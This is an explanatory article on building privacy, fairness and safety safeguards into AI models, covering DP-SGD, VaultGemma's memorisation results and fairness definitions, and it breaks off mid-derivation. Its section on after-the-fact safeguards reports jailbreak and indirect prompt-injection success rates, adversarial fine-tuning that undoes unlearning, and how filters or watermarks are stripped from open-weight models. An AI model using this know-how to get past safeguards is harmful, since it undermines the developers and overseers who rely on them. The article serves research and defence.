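# Building Safeguards into AI Models: Architectures and Training Algorithms for Privacy, Fairness, Traceability and Safety

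## What it means to build a safeguard into a model

A safeguard on an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a measure that keeps the system from doing a particular harm, such as revealing a patient's records, rating loan applicants from one group unfairly, or explaining how to make a weapon. Developers usually train a model to be as capable as they can make it, and only then add safeguards by teaching it to refuse certain requests or putting a filter between it and its users. Safeguards added after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, are after-the-fact safeguards. A built-in safeguard comes from the way the developer makes the model, through its training data, architecture, learning algorithm or procedure for producing output.

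### How developers make a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with its own number in a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes how likely each token in the vocabulary is to come next. After "The capital of France is", a good model gives "Paris" a high probability and "banana" a tiny one. The model's parameters are the numbers that determine these probabilities, and large models have billions of them.

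Most language models arrange their parameters in a design called the transformer. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer an operation called attention mixes into every position some information from earlier positions, with more weight on the relevant ones, so that the vector for "it" can pick up the noun that "it" stands for. A second operation then transforms each vector on its own. At the end the model computes a score $z_i$ for each token $i$ in the vocabulary, and a formula called softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

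$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The parameters start out random, and so the first predictions are worthless. Training improves them by way of the loss, a measure of error. For a single token the loss is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. A model that gave "Paris" a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 on that token, and one that gave it 0.01 has a loss of 4.6. The training program averages the loss over a batch of text and computes its gradient: the direction and size of the change to each parameter that would most quickly alter the error. It then moves all the parameters, written together as $\theta$, a short way in the direction that lowers the loss $L$:

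$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets how far the parameters move in each update, or step. Researchers often measure the strength of a safeguard by how many steps an attacker needs to undo it.

Pretraining repeats this update over a very large collection of text. In a modest example, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, pretrained transformers with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of text, then on 50 billion more with a larger share of instructional and specialist material. A newly pretrained model does little besides continue text. Fine-tuning turns it into an assistant by applying the same update to a much smaller set of examples, such as questions with good answers.

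Even then, the model computes only probabilities. Separate code chooses the next token, usually by a random draw weighted toward more likely tokens, then adds it to the text and runs the model again.

### Four places where a safeguard can enter

The simplest place to build in a safeguard is the training data. If a developer removes documents about a dangerous subject before pretraining, the model has far less chance to learn it.

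A safeguard can also be part of the model's architecture. A model that grades knee X-rays might first have to score features that a doctor would recognise, such as bone spurs, and then compute the grade from those scores alone. The layer of named features is called a concept bottleneck, and a doctor who disagrees with a grade can look at the scores for the reason.

A developer can build a safeguard into the learning algorithm by changing how it updates the model's parameters. For example, the training algorithm DP-SGD caps the size of each example's gradient and adds random noise before each update, so that no single person's record can shift the model enough to stand out from the noise. This provides a mathematical limit on privacy loss, called differential privacy.

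Finally, developers can build a safeguard into the output procedure. In one kind of watermark, the code that draws the next token slightly favours a secretly chosen part of the vocabulary, which changes at each position. Readers are unlikely to notice, but a detector with access to the secret choices can count the favoured tokens and recognise the text as machine-made.

Where to build in the safeguard against a given harm is an open research question. Rajeev Alur of the University of Pennsylvania organised a workshop on it in February 2025, and the resulting report, *Science of Safe AI* (2025), discusses whether safety should be a constraint, a loss term or an architectural choice. The first two differ in whether a gain in accuracy can offset more harm. Suppose $L$ is the ordinary training loss and $S$ measures some harm. With a loss term, training minimises $L + \lambda S$, so harm can increase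 if accuracy improves enough. With a constraint, training minimises $L$ subject to $S \le \varepsilon$, so harm must stay within the limit even if exceeding it would improve accuracy.

The distinction between built-in and after-the-fact safeguards is not always clear, because some built-in safeguards can be removed. A watermark that acts on each token as the model produces it counts as built in, whereas a filter that inspects the finished text does not. But anyone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose parameters are public, can remove this kind of watermark by replacing the code that selects tokens.

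### Why after-the-fact safeguards fall short

Refusal training is fine-tuning on examples in which the model declines harmful requests. It changes how the model uses its knowledge but leaves most of that knowledge in place. O'Brien and colleagues quote a 2023 study by Jain and colleagues, which found that fine-tuning typically adds a minimal "wrapper" over the model's underlying capabilities and that a little further fine-tuning revives them. Often an attacker can get past the refusal without changing the parameters, just by wording the request unusually.

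*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) gives the best-known count of such failures, citing a competition that produced over 60,000 successful exploits against 19 production models. The original study, *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), reports slightly different figures. In the contest, which the security company Gray Swan AI hosted in March and April 2025, almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, and more than 62,000 attempts succeeded. The 19 comes from a later stage, in which the researchers ran 4,700 of the best attacks against 19 models, some of which had not been in the contest.

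Those 62,000 successes amount to roughly 3.4% of attempts, which is a poor defence against anybody who can try again. In the later test, a single query got the model to break the rules for between 20% and 60% of the target behaviours, depending on the model, and for most models the figure came close to 100% within ten queries. Attackers also did much better when they hid instructions in material that the model had to read, such as a log entry, succeeding in 27.1% of sessions, against 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat.

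The tally covers more than failed refusals. The models were agents, meaning systems that use tools and take actions, and the rules they broke included a deployer's own policies on data access and payments. The models are also well over a year old, but the study found little correlation between a model's capability and its resistance to attack. As late as July 2026, Casper and Mindermann wrote that both human experts and attack algorithms could consistently get past the safeguards of frontier systems. They added that developers' efforts have greatly increased the work an attacker must do. That extra work helps a company that runs its model on its own servers and can watch for repeated attempts.

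A filter is a separate program that checks what goes into a model or comes out of it, and it protects only while the developer controls the computer running the model. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave the filter out, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Casper and Mindermann estimate that open-weight models are only 3 to 12 months behind the most capable models, depending on the capability.

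Unlearning goes further than either, since it alters the parameters to remove particular knowledge or abilities. One method, circuit breaking, trains small add-on modules at several layers of the network. The modules keep the model's internal signals unchanged on harmless text, but on text about the unwanted subject they push the signals in a direction unrelated to the original one to scramble the processing. A refinement called latent adversarial training deliberately disturbs the internal signals to draw out the unwanted behaviour, then trains against whatever appears.

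These methods suppress knowledge in ordinary use but do badly against adversarial fine-tuning, in which an attacker trains the model further on the material the developer wanted removed. Casper and Mindermann report that the best tamper-resistant unlearning withstands only several hundred steps of this training. In the attacks that O'Brien and colleagues ran, 10,000 steps covered 300 million tokens, or 30,000 tokens a step. At that rate, 500 steps take 15 million tokens, about one part in 37,000 of the model's original training text, though the conversion is rough because batch sizes differ between studies. By contrast, models that O'Brien and colleagues had pretrained on filtered data withstood up to 10,000 steps.

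Privacy and fairness raise a similar problem. A model that has memorised a phone number still holds it in its parameters after learning not to print it. More generally, the Indian government warned in a January 2026 white paper, quoted in DT Next's *Flagging governance risks*, that correcting bias, privacy violations or unsafe behaviour "becomes extremely difficult" once a system is trained or in use at scale.

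### Who asks for built-in safeguards

The oldest of these demands is already law. Article 25 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), known as the General Data Protection Regulation, requires "data protection by design and by default". Whoever decides how to process personal data must put protective measures in place both when choosing the means of processing and during the processing. The measures must be "appropriate" in light of the state of the art, the cost and the risks. The article's opening paragraph gives the example of pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes, but an engineer cannot learn from this example how much a trained model may reveal about one person. According to *Data Protection by Design and by Default*, a legal analysis from before the regulation took effect, the article's flaws would probably limit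 its influence on how developers build information systems.

For AI in particular, Dainow and Brey (2021) wrote *Ethics By Design and Ethics of Use Approaches for Artificial Intelligence* to guide researchers seeking EU funding. The European Commission asked a panel of experts for this guidance, which is neither mandatory nor official EU policy. It is meant to prevent ethical problems instead of repairing them later. Dainow and Brey start from six principles, including privacy, fairness and transparency, and assign tasks to each of six phases of development, from setting objectives to testing. Some of the tasks are demanding. For example, developers should be able, whenever possible, to determine which training data a system used, but they must work out how to do so themselves. Dainow and Brey suggest only general technical measures, such as encryption, aggregation and checks for biased data,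 and acknowledge that suitable tools "may not be readily available".

India's Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser released its white paper on AI governance on 23 January 2026. The paper proposes what the Office calls a techno-legal approach, in which legal duties take effect through a system's design as well as through penalties after the event. IANS, in *Centre releases white paper on strengthening AI governance* (2026), describes it as an explanatory document to support deliberation, so it is not binding. Its proposals run from data collection through training to the operation of agents. The law firm AMLEGALS, in *Top 14 Insights from “Techno Legal Whitepaper on Strengthening AI Governance”*, lists differential privacy among the recommended tools, along with homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on data that stays encrypted. Naming these tools makes the paper more specific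 than the European texts, but does not establish how strong their protection must be. DT Next reports that the Office also concedes that many of the tools are immature, lack standards and have no formal legal recognition.

The Singapore Consensus of July 2026, which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, is unusual in describing itself as a scientific agenda and "not a policy document". It calls for research on shared filters for pretraining data and on unlearning that survives tampering. Its contributors are also the most candid about the state of the art, writing that methods for making a system safe by design, with numerical limits on how likely certain behaviours are, are not yet common or practical for frontier AI.

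A developer who wanted to comply with all four documents would therefore know which harms to prevent and at what stage to consider them, but would still have to choose the methods.

### Four questions to put to every method

Safeguards differ in what they guarantee. Differential privacy comes with a theorem that limits how much one unit of data can change the outcome of training, whereas data filtering comes with test scores, which hold only for the tests that somebody ran. *Science of Safe AI* notes that testing offers no formal guarantee, while formal verification does but scales badly and often cannot handle properties that depend on meaning. For example, a program can check whether an aircraft stays below a given altitude, but it cannot check whether a chatbot gives harmful advice until somebody turns that requirement into a specification, a precise statement of what the system must or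 must not do.

The value of a safeguard in an open-weight model often depends on whether it survives modification of the model. A useful assessment specifies the modification, such as a given number of fine-tuning steps on a particular dataset or replacement of the code that samples tokens. Outsiders cannot directly alter a closed model's parameters, so a fragile safeguard may still be a good one there.

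Safeguards also have drawbacks, of which computing time is often the smallest. O'Brien and colleagues' data-filtering classifier took an estimated 0.83% of the training computation. A safeguard can also make the model less useful or conflict with another safeguard. In its summary of the Indian white paper, the Independent Directors Databank (2026) mentions conflicts between privacy and model performance, and between fairness and data minimisation. The second conflict arises because a developer needs to know people's ethnicity to check how a model treats different ethnic groups, while data minimisation is a reason not to collect that information.

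Finally, at what scale has anyone shown the method to work? A technique that succeeds on a small image classifier may fail or become too expensive on a language model with a million times as many parameters. Even the 6.9-billion-parameter models of O'Brien and colleagues were built for research, and the team did not try to match the best models of that size. It stopped training once the unfiltered model answered half the questions on a biology benchmark correctly, and used the rest of its computing budget for the filtering experiments.

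## Limiting what a model can reveal about any one training example

A language model can reproduce passages of its training text word for word, and web text contains phone numbers, home addresses and accounts of people's illnesses. Developers try to filter this information out before training, but they miss some of it. Differential privacy covers what the filters miss by limiting how much any one piece of data can change the trained model, whatever that piece contains.

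### What the guarantee allows

Let $M$ be a training procedure that involves chance, $D$ a dataset, and $D'$ the same dataset with one unit of data added or removed. A unit might be a document, or everything that one person wrote. Let $S$ be any set of possible results, such as all the trained models that correctly complete the sentence "Ann Lee's diagnosis is". The procedure satisfies $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differential privacy if, for every such pair of datasets and every $S$,

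$$P[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \cdot P[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

Researchers call $\varepsilon$ the privacy budget, and a smaller budget means stronger protection. At $\varepsilon = 2$, the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 7.4. Suppose a model trained without Ann's record has a 1 in 1,000 chance of completing the sentence correctly by luck. Including her record in the training data can raise that chance to at most 7.4 in 1,000, plus $\delta$.

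The $\delta$ allows for rare failures. A procedure that published each record in full with probability $\delta$ would still satisfy the definition, so $\delta$ must be far smaller than one divided by the number of records.

With a privacy budget of $\varepsilon = 2$, which is respectable for machine learning, somebody who starts with even odds on whether Ann's record was in the data could, in the worst case, end up 88% sure. Differential privacy protects a secret much better when it is hard to guess. Che, Xu and Yuan (2026) show in *Memorization Is Not Extraction* that if an attacker would guess a secret with probability $g$ had the model never trained on it, an attacker who can query the trained model succeeds with probability at most $\delta + e^{\varepsilon} g$. For a random four-digit PIN and $\varepsilon = 2$, that is about 7.4 in 10,000. For a yes-or-no fact with even odds, the bound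 is above 1 and so sets no limit, and even a tighter version in the same paper allows 93%.

The guarantee also continues to hold after the developer releases the parameters. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) notes that any later use counts as post-processing, and post-processing cannot weaken differential privacy. Very few safeguards survive modification of the model, but this limit still applies if an attacker fine-tunes an open-weight model, studies its parameters or prompts it a million times, as long as the attacker has no other access to the training data.

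### How DP-SGD works

DP-SGD replaces the ordinary training update with a noisy one. For each update, every training example enters the batch independently with a small fixed probability, so batch size varies a little from step to step. This is called Poisson sampling, and it helps privacy because an attacker cannot tell which steps used a given example. Ordinary training instead shuffles the data and divides it into equal batches. According to Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, most practical implementations of DP-SGD also shuffle, but their reported privacy figures assume Poisson sampling. Shuffling has weaker provable guarantees, so those figures can overstate the model's privacy.

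Next, the program computes a separate gradient for every example in the batch. Ordinary training needs only the average, and keeping the gradients apart takes extra memory and computing time.

The program then clips each gradient $g$ to a maximum length $C$:

$$\text{clip}(g) = g \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert g \rVert}\right)$$

In a model with two parameters, an example might have the gradient (3, 4), whose length is $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$. If the cap $C$ is 1, clipping multiplies this gradient by 1/5 to get (0.6, 0.8), which points the same way but has length 1. A second example's gradient of (0.3, 0.4) has length 0.5, so clipping leaves it unchanged. Clipping thus reduces the first example's effect on the model from ten times the second's to twice the second's. Without the cap, no fixed amount of noise would be guaranteed to hide a single example's effect.

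After that the program sums the clipped gradients, adds noise and divides by the expected batch size $B$:

$$\tilde{g} = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_i \text{clip}(g_i) + \sigma C z\right)$$

Here $z$ contains one independent draw from a normal distribution for each parameter, and $\sigma$ is the noise multiplier. An ordinary optimiser then updates the parameters with $\tilde{g}$ in place of the true gradient. Clipping and noise both weaken the signal from unusual examples, so accuracy tends to drop most for minority groups.

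Every update reveals a little about the training data, and privacy accounting tracks the total. The simplest method adds up the privacy budgets of all the steps, but after 100,000 steps the sum would usually be too large to provide a useful guarantee. Modern accounting programs instead track the whole probability distribution of the privacy loss. This gives a much smaller total because most steps do not use a given record, and the random losses from the steps that do rarely all have the same sign. Developers tend to choose $\varepsilon$, $\delta$, the batch size and the number of steps first, then solve for the smallest $\sigma$ that meets the privacy target.

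### Why private training needs enormous batches

In the formula for $\tilde{g}$, the noise term does not grow with the batch, so dividing by a larger $B$ shrinks it, while the average of the gradients stays about the same size.

Google trained VaultGemma, a model with 1 billion parameters, using DP-SGD with a noise multiplier of 0.614 and an expected batch of 517,989 sequences. The noise on each parameter was therefore about 0.0000012 times $C$, and the noise vector across all parameters was about $0.04C$ long. The average clipped gradient can be at most $C$ long and is normally much shorter, since examples pull in different directions, but it can still be discernible despite the noise. With the same multiplier and a batch of 1,024, the noise vector would be about $19C$ long, far longer than any average clipped gradient. A smaller batch permits a somewhat smaller multiplier, because each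 sequence takes part in fewer steps, but nowhere near the 500-fold reduction needed to offset the smaller batch.

In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied how best to divide a fixed amount of computing between model size, batch size and number of training steps. They trained BERT models, which learn to fill in masked words, at sizes from 4.5 million to 778 million parameters and with 18 levels of noise. They then fitted a function to the losses to predict the loss for other combinations of these settings.

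The best private model was much smaller than the best ordinary one. With $10^{22}$ arithmetic operations, the optimal size was about 100 million parameters with privacy and about 10 billion without. The computation saved by using a smaller model goes toward training on more data. A standard rule for ordinary training is 20 tokens per parameter, but the optimal ratio for privacy budgets between 1 and 10 is roughly 1,000 to 100,000.

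More computation also eventually stops helping. With data from 100 million people and $\varepsilon = 1$, McKenna and colleagues found almost no gain beyond about $10^{20}$ operations, where the best model had 114 million parameters. Further improvement requires data from more people or a weaker privacy guarantee. They estimate that an optimal billion-parameter model could need data from a billion people, an $\varepsilon$ of about 10, and $10^{23}$ operations.

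These figures rely on extrapolation, because McKenna and colleagues kept the real batch size at 1,024 and simulated larger batches by adding less noise. They assumed that noise matters far more than the random choice of examples. They also studied masked-word prediction rather than the next-token prediction that chatbots use. The assumption about noise seems to have held up, since VaultGemma's final loss came within 1% of the prediction from a refined version of these scaling laws.

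### VaultGemma

*VaultGemma: A Differentially Private Gemma Model* (VaultGemma team, 2025) describes the largest published attempt to build privacy in from the first step of pretraining. The team used the same 13 trillion tokens of web pages, code and scientific articles as for Gemma 2, an earlier family of Google models, and cut the text into short sequences of 1,024 tokens so that it could use larger batches. Training took 100,000 steps on 2,048 of Google's specialised chips. Those numbers imply that the model processed about 53 trillion tokens, which is roughly four passes through the data and about 53,000 tokens per parameter.

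The guarantee is $\varepsilon \le 2$ and $\delta \le 1.1 \times 10^{-10}$ for each sequence of perhaps 750 English words. Preprocessing splits long documents into several sequences and packs short ones together, so the unit of protection is neither a document nor a person. Someone whose memoir fills ten sequences gets $\varepsilon \le 2$ for each sequence but a much weaker guarantee for the whole memoir. In *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model, developers Sinha and McKenna (2025) write that user-level privacy would be better wherever the data can be matched to users, but most web text cannot be matched this way.

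The benchmark scores, in per cent, show what the guarantee cost:

| Benchmark | Task | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Pick the likeliest ending of a passage | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 |
| PIQA | Everyday physical reasoning | 68.00 | 77.37 | 70.51 |
| SIQA | Everyday social reasoning | 46.16 | 49.28 | – |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions about a text | 62.04 | 68.75 | 61.80 |
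| TriviaQA | General knowledge | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 |
| ARC-E | Easier school science questions | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 |
| ARC-C | Harder school science questions | 26.45 | 38.31 | 39.78 |

Gemma 3 1B, which the team treats as the non-private counterpart, scores higher than VaultGemma in every row. The largest proportional gap is on TriviaQA, which requires particular facts. VaultGemma's 26.45 on ARC-C, the harder ARC set, is barely better than guessing, because most ARC questions have four options. The team compares VaultGemma to ordinary models from "roughly five years ago", but GPT-2 dates from 2019 and still scores higher on three of the six tests reported for both. One of those three results is doubtful, because a score of 39.78 on ARC-C would put GPT-2 above Gemma 3, which is hard to reconcile with GPT-2's other scores. Gemma 3 also has a newer design than VaultGemma, so privacy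 is not the only difference between them.

No larger model with fully private pretraining appears to have been released since VaultGemma in September 2025. Google's model card, *vaultgemma 1b*, claims only that it was the largest at the time of release. But *JAX-Privacy* (2026), which describes the software library behind VaultGemma, still gives it as the example of private pretraining, even though the paper reports private fine-tuning of models with several billion parameters. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Noor, Lyu and Jiang, November 2026) gives the same example. Today's leading models are far larger, and nobody has shown that the method works at their scale.

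### What happens when text is repeated

The VaultGemma team tested for memorisation by drawing about a million samples from the training data, giving the model 50 tokens of each and checking whether it produced the next 50. A perfect match counted as exact memorisation, and a match with up to 10% of the tokens changed counted as approximate. The team detected neither. Every non-private Gemma model showed some memorisation on the same test, which suggests that DP-SGD reduced it in VaultGemma.

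In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* (2026), Diwan, Wang and Alabi ran nearly the same test on text they expected a model to memorise. They took about 15,000 passages from a public benchmark and used the 14,460 that survived conversion to VaultGemma's tokens. Each passage appears at least five times in the Pile, a large open collection of text, and its first half has only one continuation there. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of the passages exactly. Gemma 2 2B, which trained on the same mixture without differential privacy, completed 10.9%, and Llama 3.2 1B, a Meta model of VaultGemma's size, completed 10.7%. With five attempts per passage, VaultGemma's rate rose to 9.8% and Gemma 2 2B's to 13.6%.

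Memorisation of these passages was only about 30% lower with DP-SGD, and part of that difference may come from model size, because the comparison model, Gemma 2 2B, has twice as many parameters and larger models memorise more.

Neither result contradicts the theorem, because the guarantee covers a single sequence. If $k$ sequences contain the same secret, then removing the secret means removing all $k$, and the bound applies once for each removal. The factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ becomes $e^{k\varepsilon}$. Consider a secret with a million equally likely values and a budget of 2 per sequence:

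| Copies | Factor | Highest chance of extraction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $e^{2} \approx 7.4$ | 0.0007% |
| 3 | $e^{6} \approx 403$ | 0.04% |
| 5 | $e^{10} \approx 22{,}000$ | 2.2% |
| 7 | $e^{14} \approx 1{,}200{,}000$ | no limit |

These are upper limits, and a real attack may achieve far less. Che and colleagues show that multiplying the privacy budget by the number of times a record appears overstates how much memorisation the repetition allows, and they derive the exact limit for $\delta = 0$. The correction is modest. In their measure, with $\varepsilon = 2$, the presence of a record can shift a score that ranges from 0 to 1 by at most 0.76 if the record appears once and 0.996 if it appears five times.

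Google's own sampling procedure repeated some documents to favour better sources, up to seven times, though fewer than three times for most sources. A passage that appears on five websites could therefore turn up in as many as 35 training sequences. The team states that repeated sequences count as separate privacy units.

We don't know how often the benchmark passages appear in VaultGemma's training data. Google has not published that data, so Diwan and colleagues counted repetitions in the Pile, which is much smaller. One of their examples suggests that the true counts can be high. Given the first half of a SHA-1 hash, a 40-character string that serves as a file's fingerprint, VaultGemma produced the second half. That half has $2^{80}$ possible values, so five copies in the training data would not be enough to explain the result. Even after the fivefold weakening, the guarantee limits the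 chance of reproducing it to less than one in a million. But $\delta$ also grows with repetition, and by thirteen copies the standard bound rules out nothing, however random the string. The hash was presumably in many more than five sequences, as the fingerprint of popular software would be.

The two tests measured different things. A uniform sample of web text consists mostly of passages that occur once or a few times. The guarantee is strong for these passages, and Diwan and colleagues point out that even ordinary models seldom memorise them. Their own sample has only passages that recur. A person's risk therefore depends on how many times their details appear online. The guarantee protects a phone number in one forum post well, but not one that a hundred directories have copied, which is arguably no longer much of a secret.

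Diwan and colleagues also looked for personal data directly, with prompts such as "Email address of {name} is". In 2 of 200 queries, the model gave details that matched a real person, including an employee of a London council. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the council employee's details were public and nobody outside Google can check whether they were in the training data. The six templates and ten first names also make only 60 different prompts, and the researchers had the model always choose its most likely next token, so repeating a prompt should give the same answer.

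### What private fine-tuning leaves exposed

Private pretraining takes a lot of compute. Using DP-SGD only to fine-tune an ordinary pretrained model takes less. A hospital might do this with its patient notes. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, 2026) describes the aim as protecting a specific fine-tuning dataset from extraction attacks, and the method works well for that purpose.

Noor and colleagues tested DP-SGD by inserting email addresses and phone numbers into the fine-tuning data of four models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. Some of these secrets appeared once, others up to 50 times. The researchers then prompted each model with the words before a secret and checked whether its output contained the secret. Without DP-SGD, Llama 3.2 1B reproduced 16.4% of the secrets that appeared five times and 94.7% of those that appeared twenty times. With DP-SGD at $\varepsilon = 5$, none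 of the four models reproduced any secret in 9,600 trials, even at 50 repetitions. Sampling ten answers for each secret did not make extraction more successful.

The theorem does not explain this protection at high repetition, because fifty copies at a budget of 5 give a factor of $e^{250}$, which is too large to guarantee anything. The protection is an experimental finding about these attacks, and a cleverer attacker might do better. Noor and colleagues also tried clipping without noise, which carries no guarantee. It delayed the leaks in some models, but Llama still leaked every secret that appeared 50 times, and Gemma 3 1B leaked more with clipping than without it.

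The models also became less accurate at judging whether one sentence follows from another. Llama's accuracy fell from 78.8% to 47.4%, and Gemma 2 2B's from 86.5% to 73.8%. VaultGemma's fell from 54.1% to 32.4%, about what random guessing would score with three options. These losses may be larger than necessary because the batches held only 64 examples, which is very few for private training.

Private fine-tuning does not protect the pretraining data. If the hospital's model memorised a stranger's address from the web during pretraining, the noise added in fine-tuning does not erase it. The VaultGemma team warns that calling such a model "private" can create a false sense of security. The risk is greatest for open-weight models, because attackers can probe the parameters for as long as they like. Even the fine-tuning data may not be private if some of the same text was also in the pretraining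 data.

Private pretraining does not protect data used later for fine-tuning. When Noor and colleagues fine-tuned VaultGemma without DP-SGD, the model revealed 45.8% of the secrets that appeared 50 times in the fine-tuning data. The guarantee from pretraining still held, but it covered only the pretraining data. A developer who wants to protect both datasets has to use private training at both stages.

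### Privacy and made-up facts

A fact that appears in one training sequence should leave almost no trace in a private model. When asked about that fact, the model would ideally respond that it lacks the information. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* that private models tend to give made-up answers instead.

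For fine-tuning, they used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters whose pretraining data ends in 2020. They trained it on 355 Wikipedia articles about science and AI that were not in that data, mixed with 20,000 randomly chosen ones. They then had it write the science and AI articles from their titles alone. A second model split the results into single claims and checked each against the original article. On AI topics, mostly products that did not exist in 2020, the originals supported 37.7% of the claims after ordinary fine-tuning, 33.8% at $\varepsilon = 16$ and 31.6% at $\varepsilon = 8$. GPT-J scored 32.9% before any fine-tuning, so training at the stricter budget produced no measurable gain. The differences were smaller on science topics, with 56.1% after ordinary fine-tuning and about 53.5% for both privately fine-tuned models.

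The drop to 33.8% was not statistically significant, and automatic checkers make mistakes, so Ramesh and colleagues also asked five graduate students to rate claims. Among the better articles, the students found support for 54% of the ordinary model's claims and 32% of those from the model with $\varepsilon = 16$. GPT-J's knowledge from pretraining was largely unharmed.

Private pretraining had a bigger effect. On science topics, VaultGemma scored 39.5%, against 50.3% for Gemma 2 2B, which trained on the same data mixture. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, even though its training ended before those articles were written and VaultGemma's data probably included them. On AI topics, VaultGemma beat GPT-2 by 43.2% to 27.7%. The comparison with Gemma is only a rough guide to how much private training lowers scores, because no one has trained a model that differs from VaultGemma only in lacking the noise.

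This seems to happen partly because noise spreads out the model's predictions. Ramesh and colleagues found that it takes more tokens to cover 90% of the probability at each position in private models than in ordinary ones. Some of the probability that should have gone to the right name or date goes to wrong ones. Raising the randomness of an ordinary model's output has a similar effect but keeps the tokens in the same order of likelihood. In the private models, the order changed on new material, so always choosing the most likely token would not solve the problem.

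Ramesh and colleagues also tested how often a fact must recur before a private model learns it, using thirty made-up facts and the small original GPT-2. Without noise, one appearance in each of 15 passes through the data was enough. At $\varepsilon = 30$ the model needed 60 appearances per pass, or 900 in all, and at $\varepsilon = 13$ or below it learned nothing at any frequency tested. These thresholds are unlikely to carry over to large-scale training. A given privacy budget requires far more noise relative to the signal on a tiny dataset, and VaultGemma, with a budget of only 2, did learn some general knowledge from its trillions of tokens. Still, it is believable that stronger privacy makes facts harder to learn, which is a problem in medicine and law, where people most want privacy and can least tolerate fabricated answers. Teaching private models to express doubt might help, but Ramesh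 and colleagues did not try it.

### How little noise can be enough

Better engineering can reduce some of these costs, but Ertan and van Dijk prove that it cannot shrink the noise multiplier indefinitely. For DP-SGD with $M$ updates in one pass over shuffled data, strong privacy requires

$$\sigma \ge \frac{1}{\sqrt{2 \ln M}}$$

With 100,000 updates, the threshold is about 0.21. Below it, an attacker guessing whether a particular record was in the data can, in the worst case, keep the rates of false alarms and misses both at or below 27%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Increasing the number of updates to a billion lowers the threshold only to 0.16. The same limit holds for Poisson sampling, up to a constant factor.

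A noise multiplier above the threshold does not make a model private, since the theorem only identifies settings that fail. VaultGemma's multiplier of 0.614 is well above 0.21, although its four passes and Poisson sampling put it outside the proof's exact conditions. In Ertan and van Dijk's experiments, noise at the threshold substantially reduced accuracy. McKenna and colleagues' results suggest that a large enough batch can reduce the effect of this noise, but it requires more computing power.

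The theorem also assumes a very well-informed attacker, who sees the noisy update from every training step and may use any other available information. This is the standard assumption behind DP-SGD's guarantees, and Ertan and van Dijk attribute the limit to it rather than to the algorithm. Real attackers usually see much less. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* argues that when a company exposes only its model's outputs, DP-SGD protects against an attacker the company does not face, and proposes adding noise to the outputs instead. That would not help with an open-weight model, because users can run it without the noise. But those users receive only the final parameters, not the 100,000 updates that produced them, so a proof that assumed the updates stay secret might allow a developer to add less noise during training.

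## Training under fairness constraints

A private model can still treat people unfairly, especially the minority groups for whom DP-SGD reduces accuracy most. A fairness constraint is a measurable condition on how a model treats different groups that training must satisfy while reducing error. The developer must first choose the condition, and the best-known ones conflict with one another.

### Three definitions and one lender

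Suppose a lender uses a model to flag applicants who seem likely to default, and rejects everyone the model flags. Groups A and B each have 100 applicants, of whom 50 in group A and 20 in group B would default. These proportions, 0.5 and 0.2, are the groups' base rates.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, would default | 40 | 16 |
| Flagged, would repay | 10 | 4 |
| Accepted, would default | 10 | 4 |
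| Accepted, would repay | 40 | 76 |

Demographic parity requires the model to flag the same share of each group. Here it flags 50% of A and 20% of B, so it fails. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal et al., 2018) compares this definition to a weaker rule in US employment guidelines, which requires each group's selection rate to be at least four-fifths of the highest group's. The lender accepts the other 50% of A and 80% of B, a ratio of 0.625, so it would fail the weaker rule too.

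Equalized odds requires error rates to be equal across groups among people with the same true outcome. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of defaulters that the model misses, which is 20% in both groups. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of reliable borrowers that it flags, which is 20% in group A (10 of 50) and 5% in group B (4 of 80). A reliable borrower in group A is four times as likely to be flagged as one in group B, so the model fails this definition as well.

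Calibration requires that, among people with the same score, the same share default in every group. This model gives only two scores, "flagged" and "accepted". In both groups, 80% of flagged applicants would default. This share is the positive predictive value (PPV), and a model with equal PPVs across groups satisfies predictive parity. But 20% of accepted applicants in group A would default, compared with 5% in group B, so the model satisfies predictive parity without being fully calibrated.

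Fixing the calibration would widen the gap between the groups' error rates. The model would have to flag 60 people in A and 20 in B for 80% of flagged applicants and 5% of accepted applicants to default in both groups. A's false positive rate would rise to 24% and its false negative rate would fall to 4%, while B's rates would stay at 5% and 20%.

### Why the definitions conflict

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explains the conflict with a short piece of algebra. If $p$ is a group's base rate, the model correctly flags a share $p(1-\text{FNR})$ of the group. Those correct flags make up a fraction PPV of all flags, so the wrong flags amount to $p(1-\text{FNR})(1-\text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$. Dividing by $1-p$, the share of the group that would repay, gives the false positive rate:

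$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \cdot (1-\text{FNR})$$

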